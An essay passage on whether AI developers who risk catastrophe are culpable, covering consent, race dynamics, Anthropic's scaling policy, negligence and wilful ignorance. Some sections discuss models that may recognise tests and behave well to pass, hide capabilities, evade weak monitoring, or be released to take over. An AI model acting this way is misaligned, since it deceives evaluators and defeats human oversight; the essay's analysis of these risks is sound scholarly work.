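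Life expectancy can't be all that matters when judging whether a catastrophic risk is justified, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it is. Average life expectancy is the same whether there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 97 percent of people die. Yet hardly anyone thinks it would be right to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the survivors could live for centuries.

Martin also can't compare all the benefits of superintelligence with only his share of the risk. If other people would build it without him, he mostly makes it arrive sooner. About 170,000 people die each day, so if Martin thinks superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths, he needs to bring it forward by only about half a day to offset the 80,000 deaths he expects to cause. That threshold is surprisingly low, but it assumes that superintelligence will succeed and that the dying will stop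 almost as soon as it arrives. If either assumption is doubtful, the threshold rises quickly.

### People who never agreed

Patients normally agree to their operations, and a surgeon who operated on a competent adult against his will would wrong him even if the odds of success were excellent. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches an opening bridge and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing them all. They would be mad to agree, but the driver at least asks them, whereas Martin hasn't asked anyone.

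Consequentialists judge acts only by their outcomes, so for them consent matters indirectly, if at all. It can matter because people often know their own interests best and resent having their wishes ignored. But consequentialists hold that large enough expected benefits can justify a risk to someone who never agreed to it.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that consent is no obstacle because everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström expects the average person to find the offer crazy. Neither gives any evidence about how people would answer this particular question. Even if Decker is right that people would agree, they have not actually done so. If your neighbour sells your car without asking, the fact that you would have accepted the price is a weak defence, even if it was twice what the car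 is worth.

Decker also argues that people who believe in rights can't consistently object to the risk, since they endanger others whenever they drive to work. He thinks that once they argue about how large a risk is acceptable, they have become consequentialists. That doesn't follow, because someone can care about the size of a risk without thinking that only totals matter. Drivers impose small risks on one another, almost everyone benefits from the roads, and insurers can compensate accident victims. With AI, a few thousand people impose a risk on billions who can't opt out, and nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction.

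Rights-based views also face a difficulty over consent. Häggström, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, notes that informed consent gives each person a right to opt out. If everyone could veto every large project that endangered them, hardly any would go ahead. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. That is a much more reasonable demand, but a majority can consent without every person at risk consenting. If I have a right that you not gamble with my life, it is unclear how other people's votes could take it away.

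A different rights-based view would permit exposing people to a risk without their consent if doing so improved the prospects of every person exposed. This view would allow Martin's work if he thought it made everyone safer. It would forbid a gamble that was good for the old and bad for the young, whatever its average effect.

Someone who believes in rights can also accept a risk as the lesser evil, if the harm it prevents is much greater. Suppose Martin expects that bringing superintelligence forward by a day will kill 80,000 people and save 170,000. A simple consequentialist would call the risk justified. On a view that requires consent or a *much* greater good, it probably isn't, since he saves only about two people for each one he expects to kill.

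Alexander seems closer to the consequentialist here. He takes seriously a constraint against using innocent people as means, but he weighs risks to bystanders against the good an act will do. The victims of an AI catastrophe would not normally be used as means. This suggests he could allow sufficiently large benefits to justify the risk without anybody's consent, but he doesn't specify how large.

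### Less careful rivals

Many developers argue that if they don't build dangerous AI, someone less careful will. In February 2026, this reasoning led Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to drop a well-known commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks first published in 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied pausing if it lacked them. From the policy's second version onwards, though, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections.

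Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no general commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

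Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement: its tests often leave it unsure whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the political climate is hostile to regulation, and a single company may be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

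Under version 3.0, Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, and the other is if all the relevant competitors had strong safeguards that it hadn't yet matched. If it justified going ahead partly by the risks that other companies were imposing anyway, it would have to publish its reasoning, including what it had done to encourage regulation. (Anthropic issued three further versions by the end of May 2026.)

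In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Participants in an online discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* debate whether Anthropic ever promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They point out that an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic says is missing. They think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if its own reasoning is right. Yet they accept that the problem is real and prefer honesty about it to a promise the company wouldn't have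 kept.

Anthropic's policy belongs to a company, and a fault-based account applies only to individuals. If Martin wants to use the same argument, he has to believe several things:

- If his laboratory stopped, a rival would build a similar system at about the same time.
- The rival's system would be more dangerous.
- By staying in the race, his laboratory doesn't make its rivals hurry enough to cancel out the advantage.
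- Nothing safer would work as well, such as slowing down while it is ahead.

These are all factual beliefs, so in applying Alexander's test we take as given any that Martin sincerely holds. If he holds all four, he believes that his laboratory makes everyone safer, and he isn't reckless if his own work contributes to that. If he believes only the first, he may think that stopping would do no good, but he has no reason to think that carrying on does any. Like a burglar who knows that another burglar is on his way to the same house, he can't justify what he does on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway.

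People at a laboratory with a comfortable lead would find the last belief hard to maintain. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead taking extra precautions, because the pause would end on its own when a competitor caught up. He adds that it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is only a few months.

Häggström suggests that the "someone else will" argument has helped create the rivals it appeals to. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI then didn't trust OpenAI. He thinks the argument helps explain why companies race but doesn't automatically excuse them.

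If the staff of every laboratory believe they are more careful than their rivals, they can't all be right. But Alexander judges people by their own beliefs, so they could all be innocent even though the race between their laboratories puts everyone in danger. This result is awkward for anyone who hoped to use a theory of culpability to find someone to blame for the race.

### A small part in a large project

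Martin may say instead that he is only one of a thousand people on the project. If the project carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, it causes 80 million expected deaths. An equal share of that is a 1 in 100,000 risk, the figure we began with, or 80,000 expected deaths. We also have to divide the benefits by a thousand, so if the project isn't worth the risk, neither is his share. His salary is the one benefit he doesn't have to share, and it isn't worth 80,000 lives.

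Equal shares may be the wrong way to count. If the laboratory could replace Martin tomorrow with someone just as good, he may think he makes no difference. A strict consequentialist could accept this as a complete defence, because nobody is worse off if he stays. But each of the 110 people who poured water into the bathtub could have said the same, and most of us think they did wrong by joining in.

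Being replaceable doesn't clear Martin on Alexander's account either, if he knowingly helps a culpable aggressor. If he thinks the project is justified, he doesn't need to argue that his part in it is small.

People can also divide a risk over time. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, has said that he would not halt AI development if it carried less than a 2 percent risk of extinction, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them, and several companies are releasing models. Deborah would make the same mistake if she judged each shot separately. If she reshuffled her guns and fired at someone once a day for 120 days, each shot would carry a risk of under 1 percent, but she would have a 63 percent chance of shooting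 at least one person.

If someone intends from the start to repeat a risky act 120 times, it seems right to judge her by the whole series. By the same reasoning, a developer who plans a long series of releases needs a justification for their combined risk. But a developer who only ever thinks about the next release may never become aware of the combined risk, and on Alexander and Ferzan's account he can't be reckless about a risk he hasn't noticed.

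## Good faith: unreasonable beliefs, avoided knowledge and mistaken morals

A developer who never notices how the risks of her releases add up may be acting in good faith. That is, she may be acting on sincere beliefs that, if true, would make her conduct right by her own moral standards.

On Ferzan's and Alexander's accounts, good faith alone isn't an excuse, and the verdict depends on what has gone wrong. A developer may be careless with the evidence, avoid it, or know the facts but be wrong about what those facts justify. Some who plead good faith suspect that their work is wrong but carry on because of orders, money or competition.

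### Careless confidence

Ingrid is about to release a powerful model. Years ago, friends persuaded her that AI catastrophes were science fiction, and she has barely thought about them since. She skims her company's test reports and puts the chance that the model will cause a disaster at zero. A reasonable person with the same reports would put it at 1 percent.

Ingrid is at most negligent, so neither Ferzan's definition nor Alexander's covers her. If her model is in fact about to kill people, she is an innocent aggressor, and she isn't liable even to a court order that delays the release.

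The argument for excluding negligence is about control. Sam and Ruth, the parents who forgot the bath, could have gone upstairs at any moment if they had thought of their child. But they couldn't decide to think of the child unless the child was already on their minds. So they never chose during the party to leave the child in danger. They may have made a culpable choice earlier, on their way downstairs, if they realised they might forget. That would be ordinary recklessness, and we would judge it by how likely they thought they were to forget. *Negligence* attributes a similar view to Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy, who think people are responsible only for what they do intentionally and for the results they intend or foresee.

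Alexander and Ferzan also doubt that anyone can say who the "reasonable person" is. If he has all of Ingrid's beliefs and habits, he makes the same mistake she does. If he knows everything, he never makes mistakes, and everyone else is negligent all the time. Any choice in between seems arbitrary. This is a serious problem for AI, since well-informed people disagree widely about the risk.

### Could she have helped it?

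H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, thought this argument set too strict a standard for control. He imagined a signalman who goes off to play cards and forgets that a train is due. The man has normal memory and intelligence, and nothing prevents him from using them. Hart saw no reason to accept that the man couldn't help it merely because his mind was blank at the time. Hart cared about whether a person had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take precautions. Ingrid had both, since the reports were on her desk.

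Joseph Raz thought that we are responsible for our slips in tasks we can normally rely on ourselves to do. Greenberg discusses his view together with Hart's in *What does it say about me*. Raz's view would cover an engineer who forgets to switch on a monitoring tool. It is less clear that it covers Ingrid, because nobody can yet rely on themselves to predict what a new kind of AI system will do. But she could certainly have read the reports properly.

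In *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish*, Moore and Hurd (2011) consider several replies of this kind and remain sceptical. Besides Hart's appeal to unused capacities, they discuss the ideas that negligence reveals a defect of character and that the person is to blame for acquiring that defect or failing to get rid of it. They conclude that negligence is a leftover category of cases with little in common.

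Ingrid is complacent, and we may think less of her for it, but Moore and Hurd deny that a bad character is enough to justify legal blame. If she once noticed that she was becoming complacent about something important and did nothing, we can blame her for that earlier choice, but Alexander and Ferzan would blame her for it too.

Most of this debate is about punishment, since scepticism about negligence, as Greenberg notes, usually concerns whether it should be a crime. Someone could accept that Ingrid doesn't deserve punishment and still think that she has lost her right not to have her release delayed. Alexander himself holds that people can be liable to defensive force without deserving punishment, so he needs a separate reason to require conscious fault for both. Presumably he would say that without a culpable choice, only bad luck distinguishes Ingrid from the people she endangers. But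 her carelessness also distinguishes her from them.

Other philosophers who think liability depends on culpability take a broader view of culpability. In one of Christie's examples, Albert sees a trolley heading towards five people and diverts it, killing Betty. If he had looked carefully down the track, he would have seen an obstacle that would have stopped the trolley anyway. Christie counts Albert as culpable because he failed to consult the available evidence before doing something so dangerous. Tadros, in *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, also doubts that Ferzan is right to exempt the negligent, but doesn't argue the point there. Shiffrin (2016), in *The Moral Neglect of Negligence*, complains more generally that lawyers and philosophers regularly play down the moral importance of negligence.

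*Minding Negligence* offers a compromise, in which the fault in negligence is a state of mind the person actually has, not just her failure to think of something she should have. Its main example is driving with dangerously little attention. If that is right, Alexander and Ferzan could keep their focus on a person's state of mind and still count some negligent people as culpable, though less so than reckless ones.

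Ingrid isn't much like Sam and Ruth anyway, because they forgot about the danger, whereas she has heard of it and dismissed it. Colleagues, surveys and newspapers keep giving her reasons to reconsider, so it is much easier to believe that she could have done so than that Sam and Ruth could have remembered the bath unprompted.

### The dismissive developer and the worried one

Ingrid's colleague Leo works on the same model. He has read everything he can find about the danger and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model will cause a disaster. He goes ahead because he likes the work, and he knows of nothing that would justify the risk. On Alexander's account, Leo is a culpable aggressor and Ingrid isn't. Yet the evidence supports Leo's estimate, and he at least cared enough about other people's lives to find out whether he was endangering them. It seems perverse that finding out makes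 him liable, and this might lead a company to hire only people who think the risk is low.

Ingrid's exemption is hard to accept, but Leo doesn't have much of a complaint. He is liable because he thought he was risking people's lives for no good reason and did it anyway, not because he worried. If he had believed that the model would prevent something much worse, he could have worried just as much and been innocent.

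Her exemption is also narrower than it looks, because she must be extremely sure of herself to have no significant risk in mind. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, but gives a 10 percent chance to the pessimists, who put the risk at 10 percent. Her own estimate should then be 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1), the same as Leo's. To get it down to one in a million, she would have to be 99.999 percent sure that the pessimists were wrong. Few people are that sure of anything in a young field, so many developers who call the risk negligible may not quite believe it.

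This doesn't settle every case, because people don't usually multiply their doubts together. Ingrid might have a vague feeling that the pessimists could be right without ever connecting it to her own release. Alexander and Ferzan could treat her like Red, the driver who runs a red light with only a vague sense of danger, but that brings back the problem of working out what she had in mind.

A better answer to the worry about hiring optimists is that the manager may be reckless even if everybody he hires is innocent. If he hires people for their lack of concern because he suspects that anyone who looked closely would object, he has concerns himself. Ingrid's innocence also doesn't rule out stopping her, since harming or restraining someone who isn't liable is sometimes justified.

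Alexander and Ferzan's account implies that a developer who has no doubts at all isn't liable, however silly her reasons. Anyone who finds this unacceptable could adopt the account Oliver (2018) defends in *Liability and Culpability*. Oliver thinks people are culpable to the extent that they are insufficiently sensitive to moral reasons. This depends partly on how wrong the act would be given their beliefs and given their evidence, and partly on whether they would still have decided to do it if they had cared enough about what was at stake.

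On Oliver's account, Ingrid is culpable if caring more about strangers' lives would have led her to read the reports, and reading them would have changed her mind. She probably isn't culpable if she would have studied them for months and still reached the same mistaken conclusion. This account seems closer to how most of us judge careless people, but it is hard to apply because we would have to know what Ingrid would have thought if she had cared more.

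Accounts that don't require culpability can more easily hold a developer liable when she acts against her evidence. Strawser would hold her liable for that reason. McMahan would hold her liable too, but he would say the same of a developer who had made every reasonable effort to assess the risk correctly.

### When is safety evidence too weak to rely on?

If unreasonable beliefs can make someone liable, as Christie and Strawser think, we need to know which beliefs about AI risk are unreasonable. Developers often rely on their own company's safety assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed. Among other things, Anthropic concludes that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities and very unlikely to be severely *misaligned* (disposed to act against their developers' intentions) in ways nobody has discovered.

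Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its training methods. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. (They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.)

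So a developer might rely on the report for two different beliefs. One is that the current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which METR's reviewers thought was probably true. The other is that the company's tests would reveal a dangerous model, which the reviewers doubted. The difference matters most for the next model, because if limited capabilities are the main reason to think today's models are safe, that reason gets weaker with every improvement. A developer who was just as confident about a far more capable model, based on similar tests, would be unreasonable.

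A made-up example shows how much depends on the quality of a test. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that her model is dangerous. It then passes a test that 95 percent of safe models would pass. If only 5 percent of dangerous models would pass, she should now put the chance that it is dangerous at about 0.6 percent:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.006

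But a dangerous model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well. If 90 percent of dangerous models would pass, the same calculation gives about 9.5 percent, so she has learned almost nothing. Relying on a passed test is unreasonable when a dangerous model would probably have passed too.

Whether she can be expected to realise this depends on what she has seen. Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and those examples led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An engineer who had read only the public version might reasonably be more confident than a colleague who knew about the examples.

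METR has reached similar conclusions about another part of Anthropic's reports, on the danger of AI systems automating research. METR (2026) didn't think the February report adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. After getting far more access to Anthropic's data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer can therefore be right that a model is safe while relying on a poor argument. She threatens nobody in that case, but if she keeps trusting poor arguments, she will sooner or later trust one with a false conclusion.

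*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) describes the science of losing control over AI as "nascent". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' tests. An estimate of the risk can still be unreasonable, even though there is no agreed standard for judging it. If nobody knows how to measure a danger, a developer has less reason to be sure that it is close to zero.

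For Ferzan and Alexander, weak evidence matters only if it affects what the developer believes. If an engineer reads and accepts METR's criticism, she becomes aware that her model may be more dangerous than she thought, and from then on she needs a justification for continuing. If she reads it and sincerely thinks it is nonsense, she remains innocent on their accounts. Anthropic's own report warns that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Some people at Anthropic have therefore considered the possibility, but we can't tell from the warnings how likely any of them thinks it is.

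### Deciding not to find out

Some people have weak evidence because they prefer not to know more. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch 2019) describes the head of a car company who suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate. He tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, to stay away from engineers who might know something, and never to mention the subject again. The tests are fraudulent, but he never has more than a suspicion.

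Sarch calls this *wilful ignorance*. On Sarch's account, a person must have a sufficiently serious suspicion that something is true and deliberately fail to take reasonably available steps to find out. The level of suspicion required may depend on how much harm is at stake, Sarch adds, so a fairly small suspicion might be enough when the potential harm is catastrophic.

Owen, who decides when his laboratory's models are ready for release, fits the definition. He thinks there is a 30 percent chance that his newest model could really help someone make a pathogen. A two-week test would settle the question, but he cancels it because a bad result would ruin the launch.

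Alexander and Ferzan regard the typical wilfully ignorant person as reckless, and Sarch agrees that such a person is always at least reckless. This is because of the first condition, since Owen has a risk in mind and goes ahead. Unlike Ingrid, he can't say that the danger never seemed real to him. So if he intends to release the model anyway, he is a culpable aggressor unless something justifies the risk.

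Skipping the test would be hard to justify. Suppose Owen thinks that, if the model can help, there is a 1 percent chance that someone will use it to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. Given a 30 percent chance that the model can help, the release carries 30,000 expected deaths (0.30 × 0.01 × 10,000,000). If the test would reliably reveal the problem and his staff could then fix it, he has to show that launching two weeks sooner is worth 30,000 expected deaths. The good that the model might do over the years is mostly irrelevant, because people would get nearly all of it even if he tested first.

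Sometimes there are good reasons not to find out. If the only test required Owen's staff to build a working pathogen, he would be right to refuse. But he would still be aware of the risk and would have to consider it when deciding whether to release the model.

American courts often treat wilful ignorance as if it were knowledge, on the theory that it is equally culpable. Sarch thinks this is true only in some cases and asks courts to restrict the rule to those cases. He also criticises the *Model Penal Code*'s "high probability" test for knowledge. The test excludes people like Owen, who avoid investigating a suspicion of 30 or 40 percent, but includes someone who thinks a fact is 60 percent likely and has no feasible way to check it. Many things about AI systems can't yet be checked, so a developer might often be in that last position, and Sarch would call her reckless at worst.

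On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, the label matters less than the size of the risk Owen thinks he is taking and his reasons for taking it. But this may not capture everything wrong with what he did. Another developer might have the same 30 percent suspicion and want to run a test, but be unable to because none exists. If both release their models for the same reasons, they take the same risk, yet Owen seems worse. Alexander and Ferzan could say that Owen has less justification, since he could have removed the danger in a fortnight.

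Someone can also avoid evidence without suspecting anything. In another of Sarch's examples, a host dislikes a guest who has a seafood allergy, and the dislike unconsciously keeps him from thinking to check whether the salad dressing contains seafood. Some philosophers call this wilful ignorance too. Sarch classifies it as negligence, but argues that the law should treat some people who are negligent in this way as reckless. A developer who never orders a test, because she unconsciously doesn't want to know the result, would be innocent on Alexander's account. Other people would find it very difficult to tell her apart from Owen.

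Another problem arises when a developer's beliefs change before release. Suppose Owen cancels the test in January, then talks himself into believing that the model is harmless before he releases it in June. He was a culpable aggressor in January, when he suspected the danger and intended to release the model anyway. But Alexander looks at what a person believes now, so by June Owen seems to have become an innocent aggressor. Alexander could still let people use Owen to protect others, because he is a wrongdoer who hasn't been punished. Ferzan wouldn't, so on her account Owen might escape liability by deceiving himself.

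Sarch argues that when a company's employees culpably hide facts from each other, the law may treat the company as if it knew them. Ferzan (2020), in *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, finds his discussion of corporations particularly illuminating. Sarch's argument doesn't transfer directly to a theory about individuals. If Owen hides his suspicion from the board, the board members who approve the release may be innocent while he is not. But if they have told him never to bring them bad news, they probably had some idea of what he might bring.

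### Right about the facts, wrong about morality

Clara has read the evidence carefully and thinks her project carries a 5 percent risk of human extinction. She also believes the project is right. She has studied moral philosophy for years and is convinced that the happiness of future machines could make up for the loss of humanity. Let us suppose that she is mistaken and that nothing else justifies the risk.

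Like the driver who thinks a round of golf is worth endangering strangers for, Clara meets Alexander's definition, which applies to a person "regardless of whether he believes it will be unjustifiable". In an early version of his account, which Alexander quotes, Quong agrees that people can be liable when their actions would be permissible only if some false moral belief were true.

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen would object that Clara is doing her best. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

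1. If someone does wrong out of ignorance, we can blame her for it only if we can blame her for the ignorance.
2. We can blame her for the ignorance only if it results from some earlier wrong for which we can blame her, such as refusing to listen to objections.
3. Either she knew that the earlier wrong was wrong, or she was ignorant of that too, in which case we have to go back further.
4. So we can blame her only if, at some point, she did something that she believed to be wrong.

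Rosen applies this to a slave owner in the ancient Near East who grew up in a society where nobody questioned slavery. He does something terrible, but Rosen thinks it would be unfair to blame him for failing to see what hardly anyone around him saw. Clara, who has listened to all the objections and honestly rejected them, may be just as blameless.

Elizabeth Harman rejects the first step. She describes a man who kills innocent people to protect his Mafia family's business, sincerely believing that loyalty requires it. His sincerity doesn't make us think any better of the killings. Harman thinks people are blameworthy when their wrongdoing shows that they don't care enough about what matters morally, as it does when someone knows he is killing innocent people and isn't put off by it.

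Alexander and Ferzan are in an awkward position between the two sides. They excuse Ingrid because she couldn't choose to avoid a risk she was unaware of. Zimmerman and Rosen can reply that Clara likewise couldn't choose to respond to a moral reason she was unaware of. Alexander and Ferzan then have to explain why lack of awareness excuses Ingrid but not Clara.

The best reply draws on Alexander and Ferzan's idea that culpability consists in insufficient concern for other people. Clara knows that she may be killing billions of people and decides that she is willing to, which shows how little weight she gives their lives. Ingrid's decision doesn't show this, because as far as she knows no lives are at stake. This reply is close to Harman's view, and it explains the difference between the two cases. But it bases the theory on concern rather than control, which makes it harder to explain why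 carelessness like Ingrid's can't also show a lack of concern.

The reply is also less convincing when the moral question is hard. Mafia killings are obviously wrong, but thoughtful people have argued for decades over whether a small risk to everyone now alive could be worth an enormous benefit to future beings. On Alexander's account, someone on the wrong side of that argument could be a culpable aggressor even though she could hardly have tried harder to get it right. Alexander doesn't list careful moral mistakes among the things that affect culpability, though it would be natural to treat them as reducing it. He does mention the quality of a person's deliberation.

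The same rule applies to anyone who wants to stop Clara by force. His sincerity won't excuse him if he is wrong about what morality permits him to do to her. If he knows that a court order would be enough but kills her because he believes that reckless developers deserve to die, he would be a culpable aggressor too.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) presents people like Clara as a real danger. It argues that many influential employees of AI companies lean towards *total utilitarianism*, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, whoever or whatever enjoys it. This view might recommend replacing people with AIs if AIs could be far happier and far more numerous. The essay describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control, and utilitarians then feel tempted to release AIs that could take over. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates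 that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that roughly another 5 percent accept it because they expect AI to be fitter to survive.

This calls for caution, because Critch's figures are one person's estimates, and much of the essay's evidence about particular people consists of their friendships, their marriages and their connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. A utilitarian might also accept less risk of extinction than her colleagues, because she counts the loss of every future generation as well as the deaths of people alive today.

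Even a developer who holds the view that the AI Frontiers essay warns about isn't an aggressor unless she intends an act that would unjustifiably endanger people. The essay suggests that the government could eventually block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. A fault-based account doesn't support restricting people because of their philosophy, although their philosophy might be evidence of what they intend.

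If someone does intend such an act, Alexander would take her factual beliefs as given, but not her moral ones. He would therefore accept Clara's belief about whether a machine can feel pleasure, however odd, but disregard her belief about whether its pleasure could justify killing people.

### Orders, careers and competitors

Priya thinks her laboratory's next release poses an unjustifiable risk. She prepares it anyway because her manager has told her to and she is afraid of losing her job. She believes she is acting wrongly, so she can't appeal to a mistake of any kind, and only the pressure she is under might excuse her.

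Alexander counts people as innocent if they act under *duress*, meaning a sufficiently serious threat, but he doesn't say exactly how serious the threat has to be. In the *Model Penal Code*, duress requires the use or threat of unlawful force, against the person or someone else, that a person of reasonable firmness would have been unable to resist. The defence isn't available to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where duress was likely.

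Priya's manager may dismiss her, but he isn't threatening anyone with force. She may lose a large salary, shares she hasn't yet received, and a career she has spent years building. If she is working abroad, she may have to leave the country. These are real losses, but most of us wouldn't accept them as an excuse for taking part even in something much less serious than a catastrophe. A lorry driver who knows his brakes are failing can't excuse himself by saying that his boss would have sacked him for refusing to drive.

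In a harder example of Sarch's, a domineering boss bullies his secretary into helping him commit fraud. Sarch supposes that the abuse greatly reduces her culpability but stops just short of duress. Few AI engineers are in such a weak position. Skilled engineers can usually find other work, and anyone who can resign without great hardship is hardly under duress.

An order doesn't help Priya much either, unless it changes what she believes. A junior engineer may assume her managers have seen safety tests that she hasn't. If she therefore believes the release is safe, she is innocent on Alexander's account because of that belief, which the order only helps to explain. If she obeys while still thinking the risk is unjustifiable, she knowingly helps to impose it.

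Executives more often complain about competition. The head of a laboratory may feel she has no choice, because investors will abandon her if a rival gets ahead. If she believes the rival would be more dangerous, she may have a justification, in which case she doesn't need an excuse. If she is only afraid that her company will fail, she is in the same position as Priya, but with more money at stake. She also chose to enter the race, and could probably have foreseen the pressure.

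An engineer would be under genuine duress if a dictator threatened to kill her children unless she finished a military AI system. Alexander would probably count her as innocent. Christie might not, since he suggests that a father who kills ten officials to save his son may still be blameworthy. McMahan would not need to settle whether she is to blame.

If pressure reduces culpability, and less culpable people are liable to less harm, Priya may be liable to less harm than her manager. Suppose a regulator could prevent the release by barring either Priya or her manager from working on AI for a year. It would then have a reason to bar the manager, even if Priya had done more of the work.

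## What may be done about developers who are not culpable

On fault-based accounts, a researcher who isn't culpable keeps her right not to be harmed or restrained, but other people may sometimes be permitted to override it. Someone like Clara, whose good faith rests on a moral mistake, may still be culpable. According to Alexander, anyone may use force against an innocent aggressor if doing so is the lesser evil, and a person under threat may also have an excuse or an agent-relative permission for using it.

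Ferzan agrees that liability isn't the only ground for defensive harm. She thinks that if you may kill an innocent man who is falling down a well towards you, the reason is that it would be unfair to make you put his life ahead of yours. She groups innocent aggressors with this man.

### One against one

An innocent aggressor is about to kill one person, and a stranger can prevent this only by killing the aggressor. On Alexander's view, the stranger must stand aside because he has no reason to prefer either the aggressor or the victim.

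The victim himself may have an excuse like duress. The test is whether a person of reasonable firmness would have done the same, given how likely the harm was and how bad it would be. Alexander doesn't decide whether this is an excuse or a permission, though the difference matters to the aggressor, because if it is only an excuse, the victim wrongs her by killing her. Either way, a victim who can save himself by running away, or by accepting some cuts and bruises, has to do that instead.

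Changing the numbers changes the result. If one innocent aggressor threatens two people, the stranger may kill her so that fewer people die. If two innocent aggressors threaten one person, he must leave them alone, and might even be justified in using force against the victim to stop him killing them. Alexander adds that other differences could favour one side, such as the victim being on the verge of curing cancer. (Some AI researchers would claim this in their own favour.)

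Many people apply a stricter standard to the trolley case, on which a slight net gain isn't enough, and killing one to save two probably wouldn't meet it. The stricter standard fits better with the idea that the aggressor still has a right, since a right that could be overridden whenever doing so saved one extra life would hardly protect her. The two standards differ less over mild restraints, because a few weeks' delay is a much smaller harm than a death.

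### The soldier at the missile silo

The case of the indoctrinated soldier on his way to the missile silo shows how far lesser-evil reasoning can go. An American spy has reported that the dictator will order a launch against the United States at noon. A special forces team is waiting near the silo, but nobody can stop the soldier once he starts his shift at 11:45.

Alexander thinks the team would be justified in shooting him, even though he is innocent, because his death is a lesser evil than the attack. The team wouldn't be using him as a means, since they gain nothing from his presence. If the missile were going to kill only one person, shooting him would not be justified, though the intended victim might be excused for doing it.

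So being innocent, or having no harmful intention, does not always rule out the use of force against a person. But Alexander stipulates that the order is coming, the soldier will obey, this is the last chance to stop him, and shooting him will work. Nobody knows anything comparable about an AI researcher, and private violence against one would not meet these conditions.

A more modest conclusion does apply to AI developers. Suppose an engineer is due to start a training run tomorrow and doesn't know it is dangerous. If a regulator orders her to wait, she can't object merely that she is innocent and hasn't done anything yet. She can still object that the danger is doubtful, that waiting won't reduce it, or that a milder measure would be enough.

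### When everyone is under threat

Only people under threat can use the agent-relative ground. But an AI system that might kill everybody threatens everybody, so every person on Earth might seem to have a special permission to defend himself against the people building it.

The defender doesn't gain much from this excuse, because it depends on the danger to him or his family, whereas a lesser-evil comparison adds up the danger to everyone. If a training run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing us all, the risk to each of us is one that a person of reasonable firmness accepts in traffic. Someone who thought disaster was nearly certain would have more to fear, but he would also have to believe that harming this one researcher would remove the danger and that nothing milder would. That is hardly plausible when several laboratories are doing similar work.

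Philosophers who accept agent-relative permissions also have to explain why these permissions don't allow far too much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, if I may kill an innocent person to save myself, why may I not eat a baby to avoid starving? Defenders of these permissions add principles to rule out such cases, but some of their verdicts are still hard to accept.

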